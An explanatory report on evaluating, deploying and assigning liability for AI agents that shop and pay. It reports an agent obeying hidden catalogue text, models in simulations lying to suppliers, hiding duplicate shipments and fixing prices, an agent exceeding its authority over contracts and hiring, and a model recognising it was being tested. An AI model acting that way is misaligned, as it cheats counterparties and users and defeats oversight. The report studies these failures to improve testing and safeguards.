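# Governing AI agents that buy, contract and pay: evaluation, deployment and liability

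## What does an AI agent do when it buys, contracts or pays for someone?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions with tools. The tools are connections to other software, such as a web browser, a company's stock records, a supplier's ordering page or a payment card. When someone asks for a laptop, a chatbot only recommends one, while an agent can also find a shop that has it, enter the delivery address and pay.

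People use the word "agent" loosely, and some products called agents do much less. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade association of US retail banks, defines the term narrowly. It covers systems that take a broad request, such as finding and buying the best laptop under $500 for a thirteen-year-old, weigh the options and complete the purchase. It excludes systems that only produce text or images, tools that help a person decide, and ordinary automation that involves no judgement, such as a standing instruction to pay the electricity bill on the 15th.

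On this definition, agent payments differ from older electronic payments in when the buyer consents. Someone who taps a card in a shop agrees to that payment at that moment, while someone who instructs an agent agrees beforehand to a set of conditions, and the agent later judges whether an offer meets them. The buyer may learn of the purchase only after it is made.

Buying is also a multi-step task, which succeeds only if a chain of dependent actions goes right. An agent can make the payment correctly and still fail because it ordered the wrong part or sent the right one to an outdated address.

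### The parties

A purchase made by an AI agent usually involves several companies. The developer trains the model the agent runs on. The provider supplies the finished agent, which adds tools, instructions and safeguards to the model. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, and the user is the person or business the agent acts for. A firm that runs an agent in its own purchasing office is both deployer and user. The counterparty is the merchant, supplier or other party the agent deals with, and it may have its own agent. A payment provider, such as a bank or card company, moves the money.

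The user gives the agent authority, which in law means the power to act for someone else and bind them. A mandate records what the user has allowed the agent to do, and companies often sign it cryptographically so that others can detect tampering. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as a transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as authority, with clear roles and boundaries. A login and a spending limit are enough to give software authority, but software cannot pay damages, so responsibility has to rest with one of the people or companies involved.

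### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer's agent buys replacement blades for a cutting machine. The purchase has eight steps, though a web page may combine two or three of them in one click.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | The agent reads the stock records and finds few blades left | The deployer, who set the reorder level | Yes |
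| Search | The agent gathers catalogue pages and quotes | The agent picks the sources; suppliers write most of the content | Yes |
| Comparison | The agent ranks the offers on price and delivery | The agent, using the deployer's criteria | Yes |
| Choice | The agent settles on a supplier and a quantity | The agent, within its spending limit | Yes, until it tells the supplier |
| Order | The agent sends the order | The agent sends; the supplier accepts or refuses | Usually only if the supplier agrees or the buyer has a right to cancel |
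| Terms | The agent accepts conditions on delivery, returns and warranty | Mostly the supplier, who drafts them | As for the order |
| Payment | Money leaves the manufacturer's account | The payment provider, on the agent's instruction | Sometimes, through a refund or a dispute |
| Delivery check | Someone compares the goods with the order | The deployer's staff, or the agent if it can read delivery records | Goods can go back if the terms and the calendar allow |

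The agent can repeat or abandon its work freely until it sends the order. Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as one of the properties that should determine how much freedom a delegate gets. In their examples, executing a trade or sending an external email calls for stricter limits than drafting an email or flagging a database entry. Sending an order to a supplier is like executing a trade, so it also calls for the stricter limits.

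The line between choosing and ordering is not always clear. An agent that negotiates in ordinary language may write a sentence that a supplier can fairly read as an acceptance. This danger grows when a buyer runs many negotiations at once. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) studies procurement agents in that setting and counts accidental commitments among the risks. It recommends that deployers separate tentative actions from binding ones and enforce price caps outside the language model. The cap then still applies if a seller persuades the model to accept a higher price.

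The terms of a purchase deserve as much attention as the price. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel forty minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered exactly what the agent ordered. A delivery check only compares the goods with the order, so it would miss that the order wasn't what the family wanted.

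The user has the least control over the search step, because outsiders write what the agent reads. They can include text meant to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the user's, which is called prompt injection.

### Forty orders within the limit

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes an invented case of an agent buying for a manufacturer, simplified here and put into dollars. The manufacturer allows its agent to place orders of up to $1,000 without approval. The agent retrieves a supplier's catalogue page containing hidden text that tells it to treat all quotes from a rival supplier as unavailable. It therefore leaves the rival out of its comparison and buys from the remaining supplier at 20% above the market price. It places forty of these orders, at $1,000 each, before the manufacturer's monthly review.

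The manufacturer has now spent $40,000 on forty orders. Each $1,000 order included a 20% mark-up on goods with a market price of about $833 ($1,000 ÷ 1.2), so the manufacturer has overpaid by about $167 per order, or about $6,700 in total.

The usual checks would not have flagged these payments. The supplier exists, the goods are usable and the payment provider received a valid instruction each time. The payment law in question defines an unauthorised payment as one the account holder did not consent to, and it is hard to say that of any of the forty. No one was injured and no property was damaged, so lawyers would call the lost money a pure economic loss.

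Darapaneni and colleagues analyse the case using the economics of delegation, a theory developed for managers and shareholders. In that setting, problems usually arise because the delegate wants something different from the person who delegates. On their account, a software agent has no interests of its own, but its decisions can still differ from what the user would have chosen. One reason is that nobody can write an objective down completely, so the agent pursues the written version. The agent also acts on material that the user never sees and would have rejected on sight, in this case the catalogue page. Finally, the user sees the results but not the steps that led to them, since the ledger lists forty orders without showing how the agent arrived at them.

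They also point out that a clerk who misreads a page makes one bad order, while an agent repeats the mistake in every order the page influences until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. The $1,000 limit did so little because it capped the size of each order but not the number of orders. If the orders had been evenly spread and the manufacturer had reviewed them weekly, it would have caught the problem after about ten orders and about $1,700 of overpayment.

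### How widely agents buy at the end of 2026

Consumers can already hand the whole sequence to an agent, though few do. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, its payment tool for agents, on 13 November 2026 in partnership with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro can use the tool at first, through the company's "dots" agents. Wagman notes that the tool is OpenAI's second attempt at agent payments, after it shelved a checkout inside ChatGPT earlier in the year.

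*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an agent buys something with the Wallet. The user adds a card once. When the agent finds something to buy, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The payment network then issues a token, a stand-in card with its own number, security code and expiry date. The purchase is charged to the real card, but neither the agent nor the merchant sees that card's details. The merchant still controls pricing, delivery, returns and customer service, and the user keeps the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items.

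Wallet falls outside the bankers' narrow definition, in which the user consents in advance, because the user approves each purchase. Wagman calls an agent that needs approval every time "a faster checkout button". But OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over to the agent entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A shopper who does so will be in much the same position as the manufacturer.

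Merchants can also refuse to sell to agents. United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, Constantin reports. Other shops may turn agents away by accident. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that retailers tuned their defences to stop automated checkout and now have to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. The payment tokens work with existing checkouts, but fraud filters may still block the sale.

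The best evidence on how much agents buy comes from the 2026 shopping weekend from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. AI agents made fewer than 1% of US purchases that weekend, according to Ndidi Oteh, head of the marketing and commerce firm Accenture Song, as reported in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Two companies with transaction data support the estimate. Accertify, a fraud-prevention firm, found agent orders at 55% of the online retailers in its Black Friday sample, but these orders made up well under 1% of purchases. The payments company Adyen attributed less than 0.5% of the transactions it processed to agents. Oteh expects something like 10% around Cyber Monday next year, but this is only a forecast, from an executive whose firm advises on such things.

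*Agentic BFCM* (2026), from another fraud-prevention firm, Forter, reports that agent orders across Forter's merchant network were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. Since agents' share of orders is still small after that rise, they must have bought almost nothing a year earlier. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases, so people are using agents for more than minor purchases. Over the 90 days to 29 November, 4% of agent orders exceeded $1,000.

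In Forter's data for the week of 23 November, 80% of agent orders went through the shop's ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in forms as a person would. The other 20% went through a commerce protocol, a technical standard by which a shop hands its checkout to an agent. In early September, web pages accounted for only 15% of agent orders. Much of the change probably comes from Muse, an agent that Meta introduced that month. Muse uses ordinary web pages and placed 53% of agent orders in the last full week of November. Many agent customers therefore look to merchants like people, or like the bots that merchants try to keep out.

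Shoppers seem torn about letting AI agents buy for them. Lichtenberg reports an Accenture survey of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries, in which 74% said they would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, but only 9% were open to fully autonomous shopping.

These counts describe online retail. Public evidence on purchasing between businesses is scarcer, and much of it consists of designs. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that reorders routine supplies by itself within set limits. If a supplier proposes a multi-year exclusive contract above the agent's threshold, the system holds the deal and sends the procurement director the terms, the evidence on the supplier and the reason for escalation. The director then approves, rejects or changes the deal. The system also logs each negotiation and can lower the threshold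 if worrying patterns build up over a quarter. The design is sensible, but the manufacturer's forty orders might well have passed through it as routine reorders. The quarterly monitoring could have caught the pattern, but perhaps only after the monthly review had.

### Why tests, gates and liability depend on each other

A framework for such agents needs evaluation, which tests how an agent behaves; deployment gates, which are conditions that must be met before an agent is released or given more freedom; and liability rules, which settle who bears a loss. Darapaneni and colleagues define the expected harm of an agent's action as the product of the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act, and propagation, which is how far an error spreads before someone stops it. Evaluation estimates the probability, gates limit the authority and propagation, and liability gives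 someone a reason to care about all four. Each part is weaker without the others. A test that checked each of the manufacturer's orders separately against the $1,000 limit would have passed all forty, so the tester has to know how many orders in a row the gate will allow without review. Without test results, whoever sets the gate is guessing at a safe limit. Liability rules depend on both evaluation and gates. Wagman suggests asking which party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which requires evidence of how often agents obey hidden text and what it costs to stop them. The loss also had several causes: the supplier's page, the retrieval that let it in, the model that followed it, the authority to order and the monthly review cycle. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that no liability rule can work without a record that traces the harm through these causes, and a company has to start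 keeping that record before the agent places its first order.

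## How do agents fail at multi-step commercial tasks?

The manufacturer overpaid by $6,700 because a supplier hid text on a catalogue page. Many failures happen without outside interference. An agent can misread a request, act on a false belief about the stock, or get its user a good deal by dishonest means. The table sorts failures by where they arise, using the purchase of cutting blades as an example.

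| Where the failure arises | How it could look in the blade purchase |
|---|---|
| A misread instruction | The manufacturer wants the cheapest blades that fit its machine, and the agent buys the cheapest blades |
| A wrong fact | The agent sends payment to an account number it has made up |
| An exceeded limit | The agent agrees to pay $1,200 although its limit is $1,000 |
| Manipulation by a third party | Hidden text on a supplier's page removes a rival from the comparison |
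| A conflict of interest in the ranking | The agent's provider earns a commission from one supplier and lists it first |
| Harmful conduct in pursuit of the goal | The agent invents a rival quote to get a discount |

Most of these failures cost the manufacturer money, so it has a reason to look for them. But an invented quote saves it money at the supplier's expense. The manufacturer's accounts would show only that its agent had bought blades cheaply.

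### Misreadings, false facts and broken limits

The fullest public record of an agent's everyday mistakes comes from Project Vend, in which an AI agent ran a very small shop. In the first phase, in 2025, Claude's developer Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a fridge and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with real customers over the office messaging system. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, and its staff restocked the shelves.

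Claudius found suppliers quickly but lost money. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking its costs and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Staff also persuaded it to give them discount codes and free goods. One employee pointed out that a 25% employee discount made little sense when nearly every customer was an employee. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

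Anthropic blamed many of these mistakes on missing tools and on training that had made the model too eager to please. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on the second phase, describes the results of a new setup. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with a web browser, a system for tracking customers and orders, and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Because the model, tools and instructions all changed, it is hard to say how much the newer models contributed, but Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes.

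Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, but this worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. A manufacturer that uses one agent to approve another's orders could run into the same problem.

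Both agents were also willing to make commitments that were illegal or beyond their authority. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. They dropped the plan when another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. People stepped in both times. Anthropic had also given Claudius no means of payment, so it had to go through a human to buy anything.

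### Manipulation through what the agent reads

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the pages it retrieves as one stream of text. Developers train models to treat a retrieved page only as information, but this training does not always work. The weakness is more dangerous in commerce because the people who write the pages often profit from what the agent does next.

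Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. The customer agents searched for a service, asked questions, sometimes negotiated, and paid. Some businesses tried to manipulate them, using methods from fake credentials to prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the manipulating business when it used prompt injection.

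Newer models have replaced most of the models tested, so the results are a poor guide to how often prompt injection succeeds against today's agents. Developers still treat the problem as open. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which has a section on prompt injection in agents. Because resistance varied widely between models, a deployer that switches to a cheaper one may lose protection without noticing.

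Ordinary persuasion can also work on agents. In Project Vend, a staff member told Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted to name the new manager "Big Dawg". Claudius believed it and, after further confusion, announced that a human employee called Mihir had become chief executive. When Anthropic handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, they also found ways to get free goods.

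Sellers can also mislead an agent with a convincing fake shop. In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver warned that such shops were appearing in ChatGPT's answers, as TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reported. The sites copied a British shoe and bag brand and a furniture retailer, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT спіймали на обмані* (2026). They advertised discounts of up to 80% and aimed to collect shoppers' card details.

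In a larger test in November, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands. It collected 6,795 answers (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Of the answers that contained a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and only 9% warned against it. The results were worst for small brands.

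These were chatbots, so the shopper could still look at the site before paying. An agent allowed to buy on its own would have to notice the fake itself. Payment tokens like those ChatGPT Wallet uses would hide the real card number from the fake shop, but the shop could still charge for goods it never sends.

Attackers may also take over an AI tool inside the company they are robbing. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) reports that North Korean hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, the largest cryptocurrency theft in history. The thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal, interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, considers that tool the only new element, since the other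 steps needed no AI. The tool was not a purchasing agent, so the case is better evidence about the risk of giving AI access to valuable systems than about how agents shop.

### Rankings that favour the wrong seller

A provider that earns commission from some merchants has a reason to make its agent favor them. The user would find this hard to detect, because an agent that buys on its own may show only the offer it chose.

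Rankings can also be badly skewed when nobody has paid for a place. Every model in *Magentic Marketplace* strongly favoured the first offer it received, and the researchers estimate that answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A blade supplier could exploit this bias by replying within a second, whatever the quality of its blades. The bias also makes a conflict of interest harder to prove, because if an agent keeps choosing a supplier that pays the agent's provider, the provider can say that the supplier simply replies first.

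The same study found that the best models came close to the ideal result for customers when the search step gave them good options, but results worsened sharply as the market grew. Newer models may compare offers more carefully, but a deployer can reduce the bias with any model by collecting all the quotes before the agent sees them and shuffling their order.

### Dishonest means to a profitable end

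Claudius failed mostly by being too generous. Newer models bargain harder, and some lie. The best evidence is a simulation, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent has $500 and one year to run a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, trusted ones can go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent is instructed that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

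Earnings have risen quickly. Grok 4.3 finished with $35, less than it started with, while Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 in September 2026. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Both are well below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy could make in the year, a figure that Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page also gives.

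Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) looks at how the three models made money. Since models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it deliberately made up the number. All three models lied to suppliers by this standard.

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested but failed to get. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run, the model cut each price it had actually paid by about a fifth and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments and recorded in its notes a policy of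 hiding them.

An agent can score highly without doing any of this. GPT-6 Astra earned more than all three, and Andon Labs never found it lying. The instructions probably matter too, since telling an agent that only its balance counts gives it no reason to treat suppliers fairly. A manufacturer that judges its agent only on the price of blades gives it much the same instruction.

### When the other side is an agent too

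Agents can agree to raise prices without being told to. Andon Labs tests this in an arena version of Vending-Bench, where several agents run competing vending machines at the same location and can email each other. In July 2026 it put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on the same simulated tourist street. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how their first deal failed. The agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that they all charge at least $2.15. The others agreed, but Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty.

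This kind of cheating makes a cartel less stable, which is good for customers. One of the three models broke eleven agreements and the other two broke three in total, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). But Opus 5 still proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its arena games.

Newer models have not become steadily more honest. The data in the table come from the September tests and two earlier reports by Andon Labs, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

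| Model, with month of report in 2026 | Lies to suppliers | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | None found | Some, but less than earlier Claude models |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Yes | Started it in the arena, and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Yes | Considered it about thirty times and always refused |
| GPT-6 Sol, September | Yes, the first GPT model seen to do so | None |
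| Grok 4.7, September | Yes | None |

Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. The deceptive tactics returned in Fable 5, while Opus 5.5 no longer took part in cartels but still lied about quotes. Updating the model behind a purchasing agent may therefore change how the agent misbehaves, and a deployer can't assume that good conduct in one respect carries over to another.

Deals between agents also favour whoever has the stronger model. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models haggle as buyer and seller over real consumer products. Some models got their users much better deals than others. Weaker agents also made mistakes, such as exceeding the buyer's budget or accepting an unreasonable price.

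Newer models have not closed the gap. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold employees' belongings, and the owners then exchanged the goods. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. In a parallel experiment, which Anthropic kept secret from the participants, some people had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. According to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more per item on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price.

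The people with the weaker agent did not clearly notice that they had done worse. A buyer sees the price its own agent obtained but cannot see what a better agent would have got. This applies to procurement as well as to snowboards, and is arguably more worrying there.

Agents also make the same errors as each other. Anthropic warned after the first phase of Project Vend that agents built on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons, and that the effects could spread. If a hundred manufacturers used the same purchasing agent, one rigged catalogue page could mislead all of them, whereas a hundred human buyers would probably not all make the same mistake.

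When agents act quickly, people have less time to notice mistakes. Claudius and its AI manager sometimes wrote to each other all night, drifting from sales targets to "eternal transcendence", and staff found the messages in the morning. Neither agent could make payments, but a buying agent and a selling agent with payment access could agree to many contracts in the same hours.

### What has happened outside simulations

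Some of these failures happened in real use. Agents serving customers invented payment details, sold below cost and gave in to persuasion. Shoppers received links to fake stores, and thieves hijacked a company's AI tool. The cases in which agents lied to suppliers, formed cartels or diverted payments on a large scale after prompt injection come from simulations. Project Deal used real goods and money, but its traders were 69 colleagues at an AI company, so it falls somewhere between real use and simulation.

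Field trials of agents that run shops have also been small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines, with more than 500 users and just over $14,000 in total sales. A rare but expensive failure could easily be missing from a record of that size.

Simulations can exaggerate misconduct. Few real customers would abandon a machine over one cent, and a real head office might act on a complaint, which the simulated management never did. The arena also lets agents cooperate if they choose. Human managers who fix prices risk prosecution, but who would be held responsible for an agent's cartel is a separate legal question.

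Simulations can mislead in the other direction when a model recognises them. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth on Vending-Bench in November, with $9,628. 新智元 reports that it recalled details from the published paper on the test, and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution. Fable 5.2 might trade more boldly with real suppliers, and a model that behaves honestly because it suspects a test might be less honest with them.

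## How can an agent's reliability over a whole task be measured?

Simulated shops and marketplaces show how agents go wrong, but a manufacturer that wants to hand over its blade orders also needs to know how often its own agent will get the whole purchase right. A test of single answers can't measure this, because in a purchase each answer feeds the next action. A model may answer 99% of questions about suppliers, prices and stock correctly and still fail a purchase if it gets one part number wrong and carries the error into every later step.

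If a task has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per step, all eight steps of the blade purchase succeed about 92% of the time, and a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time. Raising p to 99.9% lifts the 50-step figure to about 95%. An agent at 99% and one at 99.9% would be hard to distinguish with a 100-question quiz, but the first fails about two in five 50-step tasks and the second about one in twenty.

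### How real chains depart from the formula

The formula p^n assumes that errors occur at random and that a single error makes the task fail. Neither assumption is quite true of real agents, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline.

Multiplying an agent's success rates on single subtasks can underestimate its reliability over a whole task. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) at Postman, which makes software for connecting programs, tested 19 models on chores inside simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login to fetch a reading. They then tested the models on chains of up to 20 of these subtasks. The models passed 93% of the single subtasks. They completed 74% of the 20-subtask chains, compared with the 41% or so expected if the subtasks had failed independently.

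The 74% somewhat overstates the models' reliability. It leaves out most of the chains that no model ever passed, and with those included the figure is 61%. The grader also checked only the final result and the earlier subtasks it depended on, so an agent could make some mistakes and still pass. But Wan and colleagues think part of the gap is real. A model that handles the early subtasks in one service tends to handle the later ones too, so failures cluster in certain chains.

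Bunching raises the success rate because the same number of errors falls in fewer tasks. An agent that gets every step right in 99 tasks out of 100 and every step wrong in the other succeeds on 99% of its steps and 99% of its tasks, however long the tasks are. But the failed task goes very badly, and a buyer might prefer many slightly wrong orders to a few disastrous ones, even if the average number of errors is the same. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found bunching within single runs of a reasoning test, where models made an error on 8.9% of the steps that followed an error but only 3.1% of the steps that followed a correct one.

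Agents can also correct their own errors. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors in ten before they do damage. Only 0.1% of its steps then cause a failure, so a 50-step task succeeds about 95% of the time instead of 61%. Agents seem to be poor at correcting themselves. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined long tasks in three domains and found that agents rarely noticed their first mistake and usually built on it until the end of the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that task difficulty may partly explain such findings, since a hard task can cause both the first error and the later ones.

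In a purchase, the timing of a correction also matters, because an order is hard to undo once the agent has sent it. A tester should therefore record whether and when the agent caught an error.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent given the same request twice can buy the right blades the first time and the wrong ones the second. Testers therefore run each task several times. They can then report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for a test in which agents handle customers' requests at a simulated shop and airline.

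To estimate the two measures, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. With C(n, k) standing for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the estimates are:

pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − the average over all tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent gets the blade order right in 8 of 10 runs, and the tester wants to estimate how it would do over three attempts. There are 120 ways to pick three runs from the ten. All three runs succeed in 56 of them, so pass^3 is 56/120, or about 47%. Only two runs failed, so every group of three includes at least one success, and pass@3 is 100%.

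A programmer can use that 100% by generating three versions of a program and keeping one that passes the tests. But a buyer who places three orders owes money for all three, so the buyer needs pass^k. The choice of measure also affects how large the gap between models looks. On Wan and colleagues' tasks, pass@5 ranged from 85% for the weakest model to 92% for the strongest, while pass^5 ranged from 42% to 86%.

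The measure also distinguishes agents with the same average success rate. One agent may always succeed at eight of ten kinds of order and always fail at the other two, while another succeeds at every kind 80% of the time. Both average 80%, but pass^3 is 80% for the first agent and about 51% for the second. The first is much easier to use, because the deployer can have its staff handle the two kinds of order that the agent gets wrong.

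Consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but the models remained inconsistent from run to run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

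The same researchers made tools fail at random, changed data formats and reworded the instructions. Most models handled the broken tools and new formats well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. A manufacturer should therefore test its agent with several wordings of the same request, since one employee may write "reorder blades" and another "we're nearly out of blades, please sort it".

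### What counts as a success

The tester has to decide whether each run succeeded, and can judge this by the final state, the path the agent took, or whether the agent complied with policy.

| Check | Evidence | What it could miss in the blade purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | Order, payment and stock records | The agent bought the right blades without the approval it needed |
| Path | A log of every action | The agent followed the usual steps but entered the wrong quantity |
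| Policy | The deployer's rules, compared with the log | The agent kept every rule and bought blades that don't fit |

Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one outcome was correct, then checked whether the database ended in that state and whether the agent had given the customer the necessary information. This makes marking fast and objective, but they concede that an agent could process a return without the customer's required confirmation and still get full marks.

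Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, illustrate the same problem with a hypothetical purchasing agent. The agent reads a purchase request, looks up approved suppliers and the remaining budget, and compares the amount with a spending threshold. If the amount is above the threshold, the agent must wait for a person's approval before it sends the order. It can still complete the order if it skips the approval, or if it uses an outdated supplier list and buys from a firm the company hasn't approved. If the manufacturer's agent spent $1,200 on blades without asking, it would pass a check of the final state as long as the blades fitted and arrived on time.

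In another version of the scenario, the agent waits for approval but doesn't record who gave it, so nobody can later prove that the order was allowed. In a third, rules that are too crude block an urgent and legitimate purchase because the supplier isn't in the catalogue. A test that counted only violations would give that last agent a perfect score, so the test set needs orders the agent should complete as well as orders it should hold back. Koch and Wellbrock also point out that software can check an approval threshold or a supplier list, but people have to judge whether a ranking of suppliers is fair.

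Some tests change the facts while the agent is working. In a task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), the agent matches six supplier invoices against purchase orders and delivery receipts, and posts only the invoices that agree. One version corrects a receipt to show that some units were rejected, so an invoice that had matched no longer does. In another, the system returns "submitted" after the agent's first posting, and the agent has to check the ledger to find out what happened.

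An agent can also do the work correctly and then report it wrongly. In the blade purchase, for example, the right goods would arrive but the accounts department would work from the wrong total. Such reporting errors accounted for 77% of the failures on Wan and colleagues' 20-subtask chains, again excluding groups of chains that no model passed. Nearly all of these errors came from two of the simulated services, so the share could be quite different with other services.

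### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose an agent completes n independent test orders without a failure. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of this is (1 − f)^n. The highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives this rate as exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. Drug-safety specialists call this approximation the rule of three. They use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

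Fifty runs without a failure therefore support a claim that the agent fails on fewer than about 6% of orders. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100 orders takes 299 clean runs, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. If one run fails, supporting the 1-in-1,000 claim takes about 4,750 runs in total.

Even 3,000 runs are too few for rare, expensive errors. Suppose the agent makes a $100,000 mistake once in every 5,000 orders. The mistake costs an average of $20 per order, but a test of 3,000 orders has a 55% chance of missing it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how little a clean record shows when harm is rare. A model that causes harm once in 1,000 prompts is 77% as likely to complete 520 prompts without causing harm as one that causes harm half as often, so a clean result is weak evidence for telling them apart. Kaur concludes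 that for sufficiently rare harms, no affordable number of routine tests is enough and the evidence has to come from elsewhere. In purchasing, it could come from a spending cap outside the model that makes the $100,000 mistake impossible.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real orders. Repeating one order from one catalogue page three thousand times reveals little about other pages. Wan and colleagues ran each of their chains five times, and they warn that counting the repeats as independent would make the margin of error about half as wide as it should be.

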